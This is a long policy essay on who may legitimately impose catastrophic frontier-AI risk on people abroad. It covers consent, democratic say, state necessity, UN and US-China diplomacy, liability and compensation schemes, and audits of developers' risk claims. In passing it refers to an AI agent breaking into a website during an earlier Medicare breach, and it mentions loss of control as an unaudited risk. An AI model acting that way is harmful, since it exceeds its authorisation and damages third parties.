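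But the waste near Naples was real and only its effects on particular people were uncertain, whereas experts dispute whether AI poses any danger of extinction at all. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases, but it gives little guidance about what to do. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, calls for "cost-effective measures" and takes each state's capabilities into account. A government could claim that a voluntary 30-day review is enough. It could also argue that people will die if AI is delayed, as Bostrom does, and that those deaths are irreversible too.

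A state's duty to protect life may also not extend to people in other countries. The main UN treaty on the right to life obliges each state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The UN committee that monitors the treaty interprets this to include people abroad if a state's activities affect their lives directly and foreseeably. The United States rejects that reading, and China signed the treaty but has not ratified it. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other states over their emissions. A Kenyan with a complaint about American AI would probably also fail.

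An American would not face this obstacle, because she lives under the government she is complaining about. If she won a ruling that required the government to prevent human extinction, Kenyans would be safer too. But the ruling might not protect Kenyans from a danger that fell only on them. The argument of Druzin and colleagues is therefore weaker when most of the harm would fall on people abroad than when the state already has a selfish reason for caution.

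### Necessity

A state that breaks its duty can sometimes plead necessity. Under the Commission's separate articles on state responsibility, also from 2001, the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed, or of the international community as a whole. A state can't use the defence if it helped create the situation.

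Hungary pleaded necessity in a dispute over dams on the Danube. It had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build them, but stopped work in 1989 because it feared for the environment and Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that such interests could be essential, but rejected the plea because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways. The Court added that Hungary had helped bring the situation about.

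Suppose the United States authorises a dangerous model without any assessment or notice, and says it had to beat China. It would have to show that a Chinese system was an imminent danger, which is hard to do if China is as far behind as Trump says. It would also have to show there was no other way to avert the danger, when it could at least have offered China a joint limit on the most dangerous projects first.

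The condition about other states' interests is just as difficult to meet. A model with a 5% chance of killing everyone threatens other states' most essential interest. The United States could answer that those states would otherwise face a 9% risk from China, as in the earlier example. If it could prove those figures, it could show that its own model had made them safer. But a court that called Hungary's fears uncertain would probably be even more sceptical of a forecast about a rival's secret project.

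Finally, the United States helped to create the race. The Commission bars the defence only if a state's contribution was substantial, so a minor participant might still be able to use it. But the United States has the leading companies, and its president says that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", so it is not a minor participant. China would face the same objection if it raised the same defence.

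A country that builds no frontier AI would have a better claim. If Kenya broke a trade agreement by blocking an American AI service in an emergency, nobody could accuse it of helping to start the race. It would still have to show that no lesser measure would have worked. Even a successful plea excuses a breach only while the emergency lasts, and the state may still have to compensate those who suffered losses from the breach.

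## Who should have a say in the decision

The United States could comply fully with the draft articles, spend six months listening to Kenya's objections to a dangerous model, and still approve the model. Whether listening is enough depends on why anyone should have a say in the decision.

### The people a decision affects and the people it binds

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces its appeal to the basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise they live under forces they can hardly control.

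The rival view, often called the all-subjected principle, is that a state owes a vote only to people who must obey its laws, because those laws take away some of their freedom. An American licence for a training run would bind Anthropic but nobody in Kenya, so Kenyans would get no vote under this principle.

Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, points out that giving a vote to those bound by a law would include some foreigners, because some laws bind people abroad. American export rules, for example, can forbid a dealer in Nairobi to resell certain chips. The dealer would get a vote on those rules, while a hospital patient in the same city would get no vote on an AI model that might kill her. It is hard to believe the dealer has the stronger claim.

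The all-affected principle can be circular. Suppose voters must choose between running a new system inside one sealed data centre and releasing it worldwide. If they choose the data centre, the decision doesn't affect Kenyans. So nobody can tell whether Kenyans should vote until the vote is over, and the result may depend on whether Kenyans voted. Goodin avoids this by including everyone whom any of the options could affect. Because almost any decision could affect almost anyone, this gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Where that is impractical, a state could accept limits on what it does to outsiders, or compensate them.

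If an AI system could kill people anywhere, a principle that includes everyone in the decision correctly identifies the people in danger. Critics object that such a principle can't tell us where to draw the boundaries of a democracy, which is a good objection to using it for local decisions, such as one about a town's swimming pool.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is more plausible if it applies only to decisions that threaten something people have a claim to. Nozick challenged the broader version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with the example of four men who propose to a woman. Her answer matters greatly to all five of them, but the choice is hers, so nobody thinks the five should vote on it. For the same reason, foreigners have no claim to vote on which engineers Anthropic hires, even if the choice affects them. But the suitors had no right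 to marry her, whereas people do have a claim not to be killed, which a dangerous AI project threatens.

It is also unclear why people with unequal stakes should have equal votes. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses a rule that gives each person voting power in proportion to how much the decision affects her. In the earlier case with a 1% risk of death, each citizen of the state of origin expected to gain 9.5 years of life and each foreigner expected to lose 3.8 months. The rule would give each citizen about thirty times as many votes as each foreigner, and the project would pass easily. Proportional voting would therefore bring back the world test, which the foreigners had good reason to reject.

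Angell and Huseby also discuss a rule, proposed by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. A woman in the exposed state could use most of hers on the AI project, but she would have less left for decisions about her water supply.

### Veto, majority, consultation and individual approval

In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) describe the principle as a claim to influence a decision, and influence can be weaker or stronger. If states agreed to share decisions about only the most dangerous AI projects, they could do so in at least four ways.

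Giving every exposed state a veto would provide the strongest protection, but it would also stop nearly every project. An American project would need approval from the other 192 members of the United Nations. Even if each were 99% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree is about 15%. A single government could hold out for money or block a cure that patients in every other country wanted.

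Under majority voting, states could approve a project despite a few holdouts. But if each state had one vote, as in the General Assembly, states with less than 5% of the world's population could form a majority, and India's vote would count the same as Tuvalu's. A state of origin could also win the votes it needed by promising cheap medicines to half the world's governments, while the other half bore the risk without benefiting.

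Consulting exposed states is much easier to arrange than giving them a vote, and it can change a decision if the state of origin learns something from them. An exposed state may know, for example, that its hospitals all depend on one old piece of software. But consultation gives the state of origin no reason to change its mind if it already knows about the danger and prefers the profits. On Maheshwari and Nyholm's view, consultation without a vote would leave the exposed states dominated.

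The remaining option is to ask individuals. If the project needed everyone's agreement, one person could stop it, and babies can't consent. A worldwide majority vote would give a Kenyan the same weight as an American, but India and China together have over a third of the world's people and could outvote many smaller countries. Some governments would not let their people vote freely. Anyone who voted no would still face the danger without having agreed to it.

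The right decision rule probably depends on the size of the risk. Consultation and a duty to repair the damage may be enough for a system that could break into a few old websites. For a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone, requiring separate majorities of states and of people would fall short of unanimous consent, but it would at least prevent small states from outvoting most of humanity and large states from deciding alone.

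### Can a government accept the danger for its people?

In *Risk, Consent, and Externalities*, Haines (2016) starts from the claim that it is wrong to expose someone to a non-negligible risk without her consent. She can consent explicitly or by acting in a way that implies consent, such as boarding a bus. Most of the risks people impose on one another involve neither kind of consent; a driver, for example, can't ask everyone who breathes his exhaust for permission.

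Haines thinks the driver can often presume the consent of people in his own country who are exposed to his pollution, if fair rules limit pollution, the country compensates people who suffer harm, and everyone is represented in making the rules. A person consents hypothetically if she would rationally prefer a world with the risky practice and these three protections to a world with neither. A Bangladeshi threatened by other countries' emissions has no comparable protections against them, so nobody can presume that she consents. Haines concludes that states may have stricter duties about risks to foreigners than about risks to citizens, as Goodin's examples of dams and factories also suggested.

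One weakness of his test is that a woman might prefer the package only because she wants the courts and the vote, and wish she could have them without the dangerous practice. A better test would be whether she would still choose the practice if she could keep the protections without it.

The test also constrains states of origin more than Haines intended. Nobody can compensate people after a catastrophe that kills them all, so even people in the state of origin would lack one of the three protections. By his reasoning, the US government can't presume that Americans consent to such a risk either.

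Haines doubts that treaties show consent. An unrepresentative government that relies on a foreign patron may sign whatever the patron wants. A representative government may sign because a stronger state has threatened its trade. And when every state must agree to a change, the lack of a treaty doesn't show that anyone endorsed the existing situation. One reason no treaty limits American AI projects is that the United States would refuse one, so it can't treat the lack of a treaty as Kenya's consent.

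Governments accept ordinary risks for their people. Denmark can let a tanker through its waters without asking every Dane, because Danes can vote the government out if it was careless, but after a catastrophe there might be no next election. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that even an ideal democracy, which could extend the vote to anyone, should limit what people may vote on. A risk of ending all future votes is a natural candidate for such a limit. An absolute ban on accepting that risk would go too far, because the same AI system might prevent a pandemic that was more likely to kill everyone. A more reasonable rule is that an elected government may accept a catastrophic risk if this makes its own people safer on the whole. It should need a specific mandate to accept the risk in return for wealth, and even then dissenters would have a complaint.

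An unelected government's approval should carry much less weight than an elected one's. A ruler who accepts a 1% risk to his people in return for chips and investment has traded away safety that wasn't his to trade. His refusal counts for more because it leaves people as they were, but it can still hurt them if he refuses medicines to keep foreign technology out. So a state of origin can't rely on the ruler's approval, and if he refuses, it should ask whose interests the refusal protects.

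Haines says a state that won't stop endangering people abroad must either build shared institutions with them or let them migrate to it and join its institutions. Migration might help someone whose farm is flooding, but if the danger is an AI system that could kill people everywhere, migrating would give them a vote but make them little safer.

### Talks at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel released its first report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about a danger is clear. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said there was currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic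 harm.

The UN's AI panel can help exposed states understand the risks they face. People can't meaningfully consent to a risk they don't understand, and most of these states have few experts of their own. The panel can't stop a project, however, and it needs governments to believe it. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wrote in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that such bodies must balance scientists' independence with political legitimacy, and that they lose their authority when they fail to do so.

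France convened the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). China's Fu Cong wanted closer cooperation and equal attention to development and security, while Michael Kratsios repeated the American objection to global regulation. The meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

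Sam Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted democratic processes and governments "accountable to the people they serve" to shape them, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). But moving the decisions from San Francisco to Washington would help Americans much more than Kenyans, because officials in Washington don't answer to Kenyans either.

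The UN Security Council is a poor place to give people in exposed states a say. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia can each veto its resolutions. The United States and China, the two main states developing frontier AI, could therefore block any limit on their own projects, while most of the states exposed to the risk have no veto and usually no seat.

### Talks between the United States and China

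The day after the Council met, Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. The two governments then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

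The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, Washington had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, which Beijing opposed. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

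People in other countries would benefit if the alert channel kept either the US or Chinese government from mistaking the other country's stray AI agent for an attack. But they have no part in the talks, and nothing the two governments have announced would limit what either may build. The Australian government would not have learned of the Medicare breach through an alert channel between the US and China.

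### What states outside the leading group want

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Its 22 supporters included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The supporters asked for mandatory tests before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution to bring governments together when a model passed an agreed level of capability.

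The call is cautious. It doesn't propose a pause. Enikos.gr's *AI* reported that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, wanted to leave undecided how the new body would be linked to the UN, so that nobody would reject the body over that link alone. A right to meet when a model crosses a threshold is a right to be consulted, and the call proposes no vote or veto.

In November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Beforehand, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, argued that the countries most exposed to AI's effects should help shape decisions, not just adapt to them. He counted 135 countries that had mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 in 2025 (Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). At the summit, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework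 for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Governments will next take up the subject at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, made a more forceful proposal in a video message to the summit. He said companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government had signed, before selling in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. States that can't vote on a project can sometimes refuse to buy from it. This works for a group of large markets, but Barbados alone would have little leverage, and refusing to buy can't stop a company from training a model.

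Many developing countries also worry about missing the benefits. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate a UN agreement on digital cooperation, recalls in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some of them suspected "safety" was an excuse to deny them access to AI. She now sees more agreement that the risks need attention. The earlier suspicion suggests that many exposed states might use a vote to ask for a share of the benefits rather than to stop projects.

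### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei has proposed that democracies coordinate their rules on AI, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict access for adversaries. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes worldwide participation as a longer-term hope in Amodei's plan.

There is a good case for starting with allied democracies. Elected governments have a better claim to speak for their people than unelected ones, and allies can inspect one another's laboratories with less fear of spying. The most dangerous systems could also exist before every state agrees.

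Ryan replies that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever alliance their government belonged to. A closed group can't see what happens in laboratories outside it, and outsiders have little reason to obey rules they didn't help write. He thinks the nuclear age is a better model, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors had to deal with rivals as well as friends.

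Broad membership in a treaty doesn't guarantee an equal say. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires its other members to do without nuclear weapons. According to Dwan's interview with Goldberg, some developing countries feared that AI safety would lead to the same kind of arrangement.

The coalition's members could legitimately accept a risk that fell only on themselves, but not one that fell on Kenya, which would have no vote. If they kept the medicines and chips for themselves, they would also share an interest in approving projects that endangered everyone else. China would remain outside, so each side could keep citing the other as its reason to build. Democracies could still begin with common tests and incident reports, if exposed states could join on equal terms and had seats when the members set the limits on risk, as Ryan recommends.

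### Strong public support

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Under these conditions, even a safe project would need public support. The statement doesn't specify which public, how strong the support must be or who would measure it.

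In the institute's own poll of 2,000 US adults that month, about 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe, or should never build it. Even if most Americans later changed their minds, we would not know what the other 96% of humanity thought.

For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, including India, Nigeria, Kenya and Brazil but not China. Across these countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

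These answers suggest that many people would not want the US or Chinese government to decide for them. The answers don't show whether people would accept a dangerous project. Someone worried about losing her job to a chatbot might still accept a small risk of death for a cure for cancer, and someone who enjoys using AI might refuse.

A useful survey would have to describe a particular project, including the range of experts' risk estimates, the expected gains, who would receive them, and what would probably happen if the project stopped. It would need to cover every country where people could answer safely and publish each country's result, because a worldwide average could hide a country where almost everyone rejected the project. A more capable successor would need a new survey.

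Interviewing 1,000 people in each of the UN's 193 member states at, say, $25 each would cost about $4.8 million, less than the cost of ten days of OpenAI's review of its own agents. Writing questions that both supporters and opponents considered fair would be harder than paying for the interviews, and so would getting honest answers in countries where people are afraid to disagree with the government.

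Even 80% support worldwide would leave about 1.6 billion people who had not agreed. The state of origin could say it had asked them fairly and taken their answers seriously, which no state of origin can say today. But it would still have to justify the danger to those who said no.

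## Paying for the risk and sharing the gains

A state of origin that can't get everyone's agreement can still offer money. An employer can pay a test pilot's widow a pension if he dies in a crash, and can pay the pilot extra for each dangerous flight whether or not he crashes. Similarly, a state could compensate the people its AI harms, or pay everyone it endangers for bearing the risk.

### A Soviet satellite in Canada

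A state bound by a duty of due diligence owes compensation only if it was careless, while strict liability makes it pay for harm however careful it was. States accepted strict liability for falling spacecraft in the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), which makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The state that provides the launch site counts as a launching state, so it is liable even when a private company launches the rocket. A launching state must restore victims to the condition they would have been in without the damage. The convention doesn't cover the launching state's own citizens, so here too international law can protect foreigners better than citizens.

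On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across three provinces and territories. Some pieces were radioactive enough to kill. The Soviet government had given no warning. Canada searched for debris until October and spent almost C$14 million, according to the statement of claim in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Canada claimed C$6.04 million. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, just under half the claim and about 21% of the cost.

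Canada's claim was modest. Schwartz and Berlin (1982) explain in *After the Fall* that it excluded what Canada would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway. Canada also did not ask for interest or the cost of American help. The settlement did not expressly admit liability. "This is the best deal we could get," a Canadian spokesman told UPI (1981).

Few claims between states will be easier to prove than Canada's, because Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs and Canada didn't have to show that anyone had been careless. But Canada still had to bargain, because a claims commission's award under the convention is binding only if both sides agree that it will be.

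A similar treaty for AI would still have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. If the treaty counted the cost of investigating and repairing a website as damage, Australia could have claimed those costs from the United States without proving that American officials had failed to supervise OpenAI.

Schwartz and Berlin also give a reason to be strict about harm between states. Within one country, a court may let a useful factory do some harm because the whole community benefits. States have no agreed standard of the public good, and nobody can expect a state to sacrifice its people or territory for the general good without compensation. This is also an objection to the world test, since a project can pass it even if the losers get no compensation.

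### Caps and pools for nuclear accidents

The nuclear liability treaties combine strict liability with limits on what victims can recover. Under the principles set out by the International Atomic Energy Agency, only the reactor's operator is liable, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and the courts of one country hear all the claims. Victims know whom to sue, but their time to do so is limited, and national law may cap what the operator owes.

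Under the Paris and Brussels conventions, at least €1.5 billion is available after a nuclear accident, in three layers. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention on Third Party Liability*, the operator's insurance covers at least the first €700 million. The state where the reactor stands covers the rest up to a total of €1.2 billion, and all the member states together provide the last €300 million. Their shares are based 65% on nuclear capacity and 35% on national income. These amounts have applied since 2022. Before then, the operator's minimum was worth about €6 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*.

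Another treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, came into force in 2015. States with nuclear power provide more than 90% of its pooled fund, and the treaty reserves half the fund for damage outside the state where the reactor stands. This is a good model for AI because the states that create most of the danger provide most of the money, and foreign victims don't have to compete with domestic ones for all of it. But both arrangements pay pooled money only to victims in member states.

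These sums are small compared with the cost of a real disaster. By April 2025, TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima plant, had paid about 11.55 trillion yen, including some decontamination costs (*Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage*, 2025). At 2022 exchange rates, that is about $79 billion, more than 40 times the €1.5 billion. (Japan doesn't belong to the Paris and Brussels conventions, so this compares only scale.) Claims Journal (2022) reported that the Japanese government had to provide more than 10 trillion yen for compensation and clean-up, and that its auditors said the process might take over 40 years.

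### A compensation fund for AI

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers how such arrangements could apply to AI that harms people in other countries, without designing an institution. Tran expects a workable system to combine strict liability, a common fund for victims, a rule that directs claims to one responsible company, and risk-sharing between states. The fund would matter most when nobody can trace the harm to a particular developer.

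One precedent is the no-fault schemes that international bodies ran for Covid-19 vaccines. People with vaccine injuries could get compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, even in countries with weak courts. Tran sees less reason for governments to guarantee a fund for AI. Vaccines protect the public, whereas most AI development is commercial, so taxpayers could cover the losses while companies kept the profits. Tran makes an exception where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits from it directly. The US government arguably fits that exception, because it has chosen which customers may use some frontier models and wants to win the race to build them.

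It is also hard to decide which company should pay. Tran describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, making the local firm liable for all claims might bankrupt it without compensating the patients. Tran thinks that finding the right company to hold liable may be nearly infeasible. That seems too pessimistic for frontier AI, which only a few rich companies build. When OpenAI's own agent breaks into a website, nobody has to trace a supply chain to find the company responsible. The problem is much harder if a stranger has modified an open model.

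### Harm beyond any fund

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a system with a 1% chance of killing all ten million people in the exposed state. If each life is worth $10 million, the expected harm is $1 trillion (1% × 10 million × $10 million). But a court could take no more than the company's $1 trillion, so its expected liability is at most $10 billion (1% × $1 trillion). Liability therefore gives the company at most a hundredth of the incentive for caution that it should have. If the disaster would kill everyone in the world, the expected liability is zero, because nobody would be left to claim or pay.

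Liability also fails if survivors of a deliberately caused pandemic can't show whether an AI model helped the attacker, or which one. A fund that AI companies pay into could compensate survivors anyway, but careful companies would then help pay for harm caused by careless ones. The fund could charge riskier companies more if someone could measure how much risk each company creates.

Insurers have a reason to measure the risk, since they lose money when they misjudge it. Tran notes that some have begun to cover losses from chatbot errors. But private insurance works best for predictable, limited losses that don't strike every customer at once. Compulsory insurance up to €700 million would give a company little reason to prevent losses above that amount.

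A charge before release doesn't depend on anyone surviving. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in the exposed state would cost the company $100 million, which it could easily pay. A 1% chance would cost it the full $1 trillion, so the charge would work like a ban. But the regulator would have to tell these risks apart, and no test can yet do that for a catastrophe. If the true risk were one in 10,000 and the regulator put it at one in a million, the company would pay a hundredth of what it should.

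*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) warns that charging innovators for the harm they might do, without rewarding them for benefits they can't sell, could be worse than doing neither. Suppose a security tool would bring its maker $2 billion in profit and people who never buy it $10 billion in benefits, but cause $5 billion in expected harm. The world would be $7 billion better off with the tool, but the company wouldn't release it if it had to pay a $5 billion charge, because the charge would exceed its profit.

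A charge also does nothing for the people in danger if the government that collects it keeps the money.

### The case for paying everyone exposed

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but will share the risk if someone builds superintelligence. They argue that she should in fairness receive a commensurate share of the benefits if it goes well. They derive from this a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which governments should consider arranging payment for people whom others put at risk, even if no harm follows. The principle matters most when victims could not be compensated after the harm, because they would be dead or the company would be bankrupt.

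They have two further arguments for sharing. Nobody knows for certain who will build superintelligence, and most people would prefer a guaranteed modest share to a small chance of a fortune. Everyone could therefore gain by agreeing in advance to share, as they do by buying insurance. This argument is weaker now than when the paper came out, at least for the United States, because a government that thinks it is winning "by a lot" has less reason to insure itself against losing.

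Generosity might also become very cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. If a state could give the whole world a good life with 0.1% of its income, going from giving nothing to giving 0.1% would matter far more than going from 1% to 10%. This is a good argument for charity, but the girl's claim comes from the danger, so she would have it even if paying her were expensive.

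### Who pays, and for what

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues develop an idea that Bostrom first proposed. An AI company would commit now to donate a significant part of its profits if they ever exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. A company might sign because it would probably never have to pay, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that US corporate law would permit such a commitment.

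What a company owes under the clause depends on its profits, not on the risk it imposes, so a company that exposed everyone to a 1% risk of death and made an ordinary profit would owe nothing. A donation could also go to a good cause that did little for the girl in Azerbaijan. And her country could hardly enforce the promise if the company, or the government behind it, controlled the most powerful technology in the world. Putting some of the company's shares in a foreign trust before the work began would make her country less dependent on the company keeping its promise.

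Pan and Cheng's tax and Amodei's coalition, both described earlier, would share security tools and chips instead of profits. None of the arrangements below both pays people because they are in danger and specifies who must pay.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Trigger | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space convention | Launching state | Damage on the ground or to aircraft | Injured people and states |
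| Paris and Brussels conventions | Operator, then its home state, then all members | Nuclear accident | Victims; the public money is only for those in member states |
| Pan and Cheng's tax | AI developers | A model's weapons potential | Governments that collect the tax; everyone, if developers build security tools |
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign it | Profits that are a substantial fraction of world output | Causes that serve the common good |
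| Amodei's coalition | Democracies with advanced chips | Membership or partnership | Trusted partners |
| Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn | Not specified | A successful transition to superintelligence | Everyone alive at the time, or whom it could harm |

### The price of a 1% risk

If a state of origin had to pay everyone in the world for a 1% risk of death, the bill would depend on the value assigned to a life. The table uses the $10 million that US agencies use, a round $1 million, and the $180,000 calculated earlier for someone who lives on $1,000 a year. The figures for world population (7.6 billion) and yearly world output ($81 trillion) come from Bostrom and colleagues' paper.

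| Assumed value of a life | Payment per person | Total | Share of a year's world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $760 trillion | 940% |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $76 trillion | 94% |
| $180,000 | $1,800 | $13.7 trillion | 17% |

No company or state could pay even the lowest of these bills out of ordinary income. If a company's profits reached 1% of world output and it divided half of them equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $53. But if success made the world economy 75 times larger, paying each person $40,000 a year would cover even the $100,000 in two and a half years.

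If the state paid only when the project succeeded, it would owe each person about $101,000 instead of $100,000. The difference is small because the project has a 99% chance of success and people killed by its failure couldn't use the money anyway. Either way, only a project with enormous gains could cover the compensation for a risk this large. This requirement resembles the world test, except that the state would actually have to pay.

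The true price is probably higher. Someone might accept $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 risk of death, which implies a value of $10 million a life, but refuse $100,000 for a 1% risk, which pays at the same rate. Hardly anyone would accept $10 million for certain death. A payment for a woman's own risk also doesn't cover the risk that her children and everyone else in her country will die too.

### Payment without consent

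On one view, a state that pays foreigners without asking them still has no permission to endanger them. Similarly, a man who takes his neighbour's car and leaves her its full price hasn't bought it. He has chosen the price himself and, as Nozick pointed out about compensation, denied her the chance to bargain for more.

Governments sometimes force people to sell land for a railway, and many of us accept this if the price is fair. The owner can challenge the price in court and vote against the government. A Kenyan put at risk by American frontier AI has neither option with the US government. Payment could still answer her complaint that the AI project makes her worse off, which is Hansson's main concern. But it wouldn't answer her complaint that someone else controls whether she lives, and she would get nothing if her government kept the money.

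### Poor states and low prices

One problem with relying on consent is that poor people may agree to bear a risk for a very small share of the gain. In the earlier two-country case, each citizen of the state of origin gained about 9.5 years of expected life, worth about $2.4 million if 40 years are worth $10 million. A poor government with debts might accept $2,000 per person for a 1% risk, and its people might prefer that to nothing, but the state of origin would then keep almost the whole gain.

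If the danger were worldwide and each state bargained separately, an American could receive $100,000 and a Malawian $1,800 for the same risk. Forbidding poor states to make a deal would leave them with the danger and no money. It would be better for exposed states to negotiate together for an equal payment per person or a fixed share of the gains.

Compensating foreigners with medicines could be cheaper than paying them cash. If the state of origin in the two-country case let foreigners make the new medicines as soon as its own citizens had them, each foreigner could also gain ten years of life. Its citizens would lose some export income but none of their own extra years. Unlike a transfer of money, sharing the medicines would increase the world's total gain. It would also more than make up for the 4.8 months of expected life that each foreigner loses because of the risk.

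### Sharing without spreading the danger

A drug formula is fairly safe to share, but a frontier model is not. If the state of origin gives an exposed state a copy of the model, criminals may steal it, and nobody can recall it. Sharing advanced chips could help another country join the race, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more competitors usually mean more danger.

The company could instead keep the model on its own computers and let foreigners use it over the internet. It could then watch for misuse and block attackers, but its government could also cut off legitimate foreign users, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026. An exposed state that wants to avoid both misuse and loss of access should ask first for money, medicines and repairs to the software it already uses, because the US government can't withdraw those once they arrive.

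## What an independent audit can check

A government that allows a dangerous AI project might defend it by claiming that the risk is below 1%, the safeguards work, a rival is six months behind, others will benefit, and the gains outweigh the danger. People in the exposed states can't tell from this statement alone whether any of it is true. In an independent audit, people whom neither the developer nor the government controls would check such claims against evidence, which can settle some of them much better than others.

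| Claim | Evidence auditors would need | Method | How sure they could be | What stays outside the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The risk is below 1%" | The calculation behind the figure, test results, incident records | Capability tests, and a check of each step in the estimate | Fairly sure what the model did in tests, unsure of the overall probability | What attackers will attempt, and dangers nobody has thought of |
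| "Our safeguards work" | The model with its safeguards on and off, security logs, interviews | Simulated attacks, and a comparison of written rules with practice | Fairly sure about known attacks, until the system changes | New kinds of attack |
| "A rival is six months behind" | The rival's released models, and secret intelligence about the rest | The same tests on both sides' models | Moderately sure about released models only | What the rival plans to do |
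| "Others will benefit" | Contracts, licences, money already in a trust | Ordinary legal and financial checks | Very sure about existing commitments, unsure about forecasts | Whether later governments keep their word |
| "The gains outweigh the danger" | The full calculation, including the foreign weight | Redoing the sum with other weights | Almost certain about the arithmetic | Which weight is right, and whether any gain justifies the risk |

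### Claims about risk and safeguards

Suppose officials say the risk of a biological catastrophe is below 1% because they multiplied three estimates. They put the chance that a capable group tries to use the model for an attack at 20%, the chance that the group gets past the safeguards at 10%, and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe at 40%, which gives 0.8%.

Auditors could test the second estimate by attacking the safeguards. If they concluded that a capable group's chance of getting through was closer to 30%, the total would rise to 2.4%. Uplift studies would give them some evidence about the third estimate. They can't test the first, because it depends on the plans of people they have no access to. They could also point out that the total covers only one kind of attack and leaves out loss of control.

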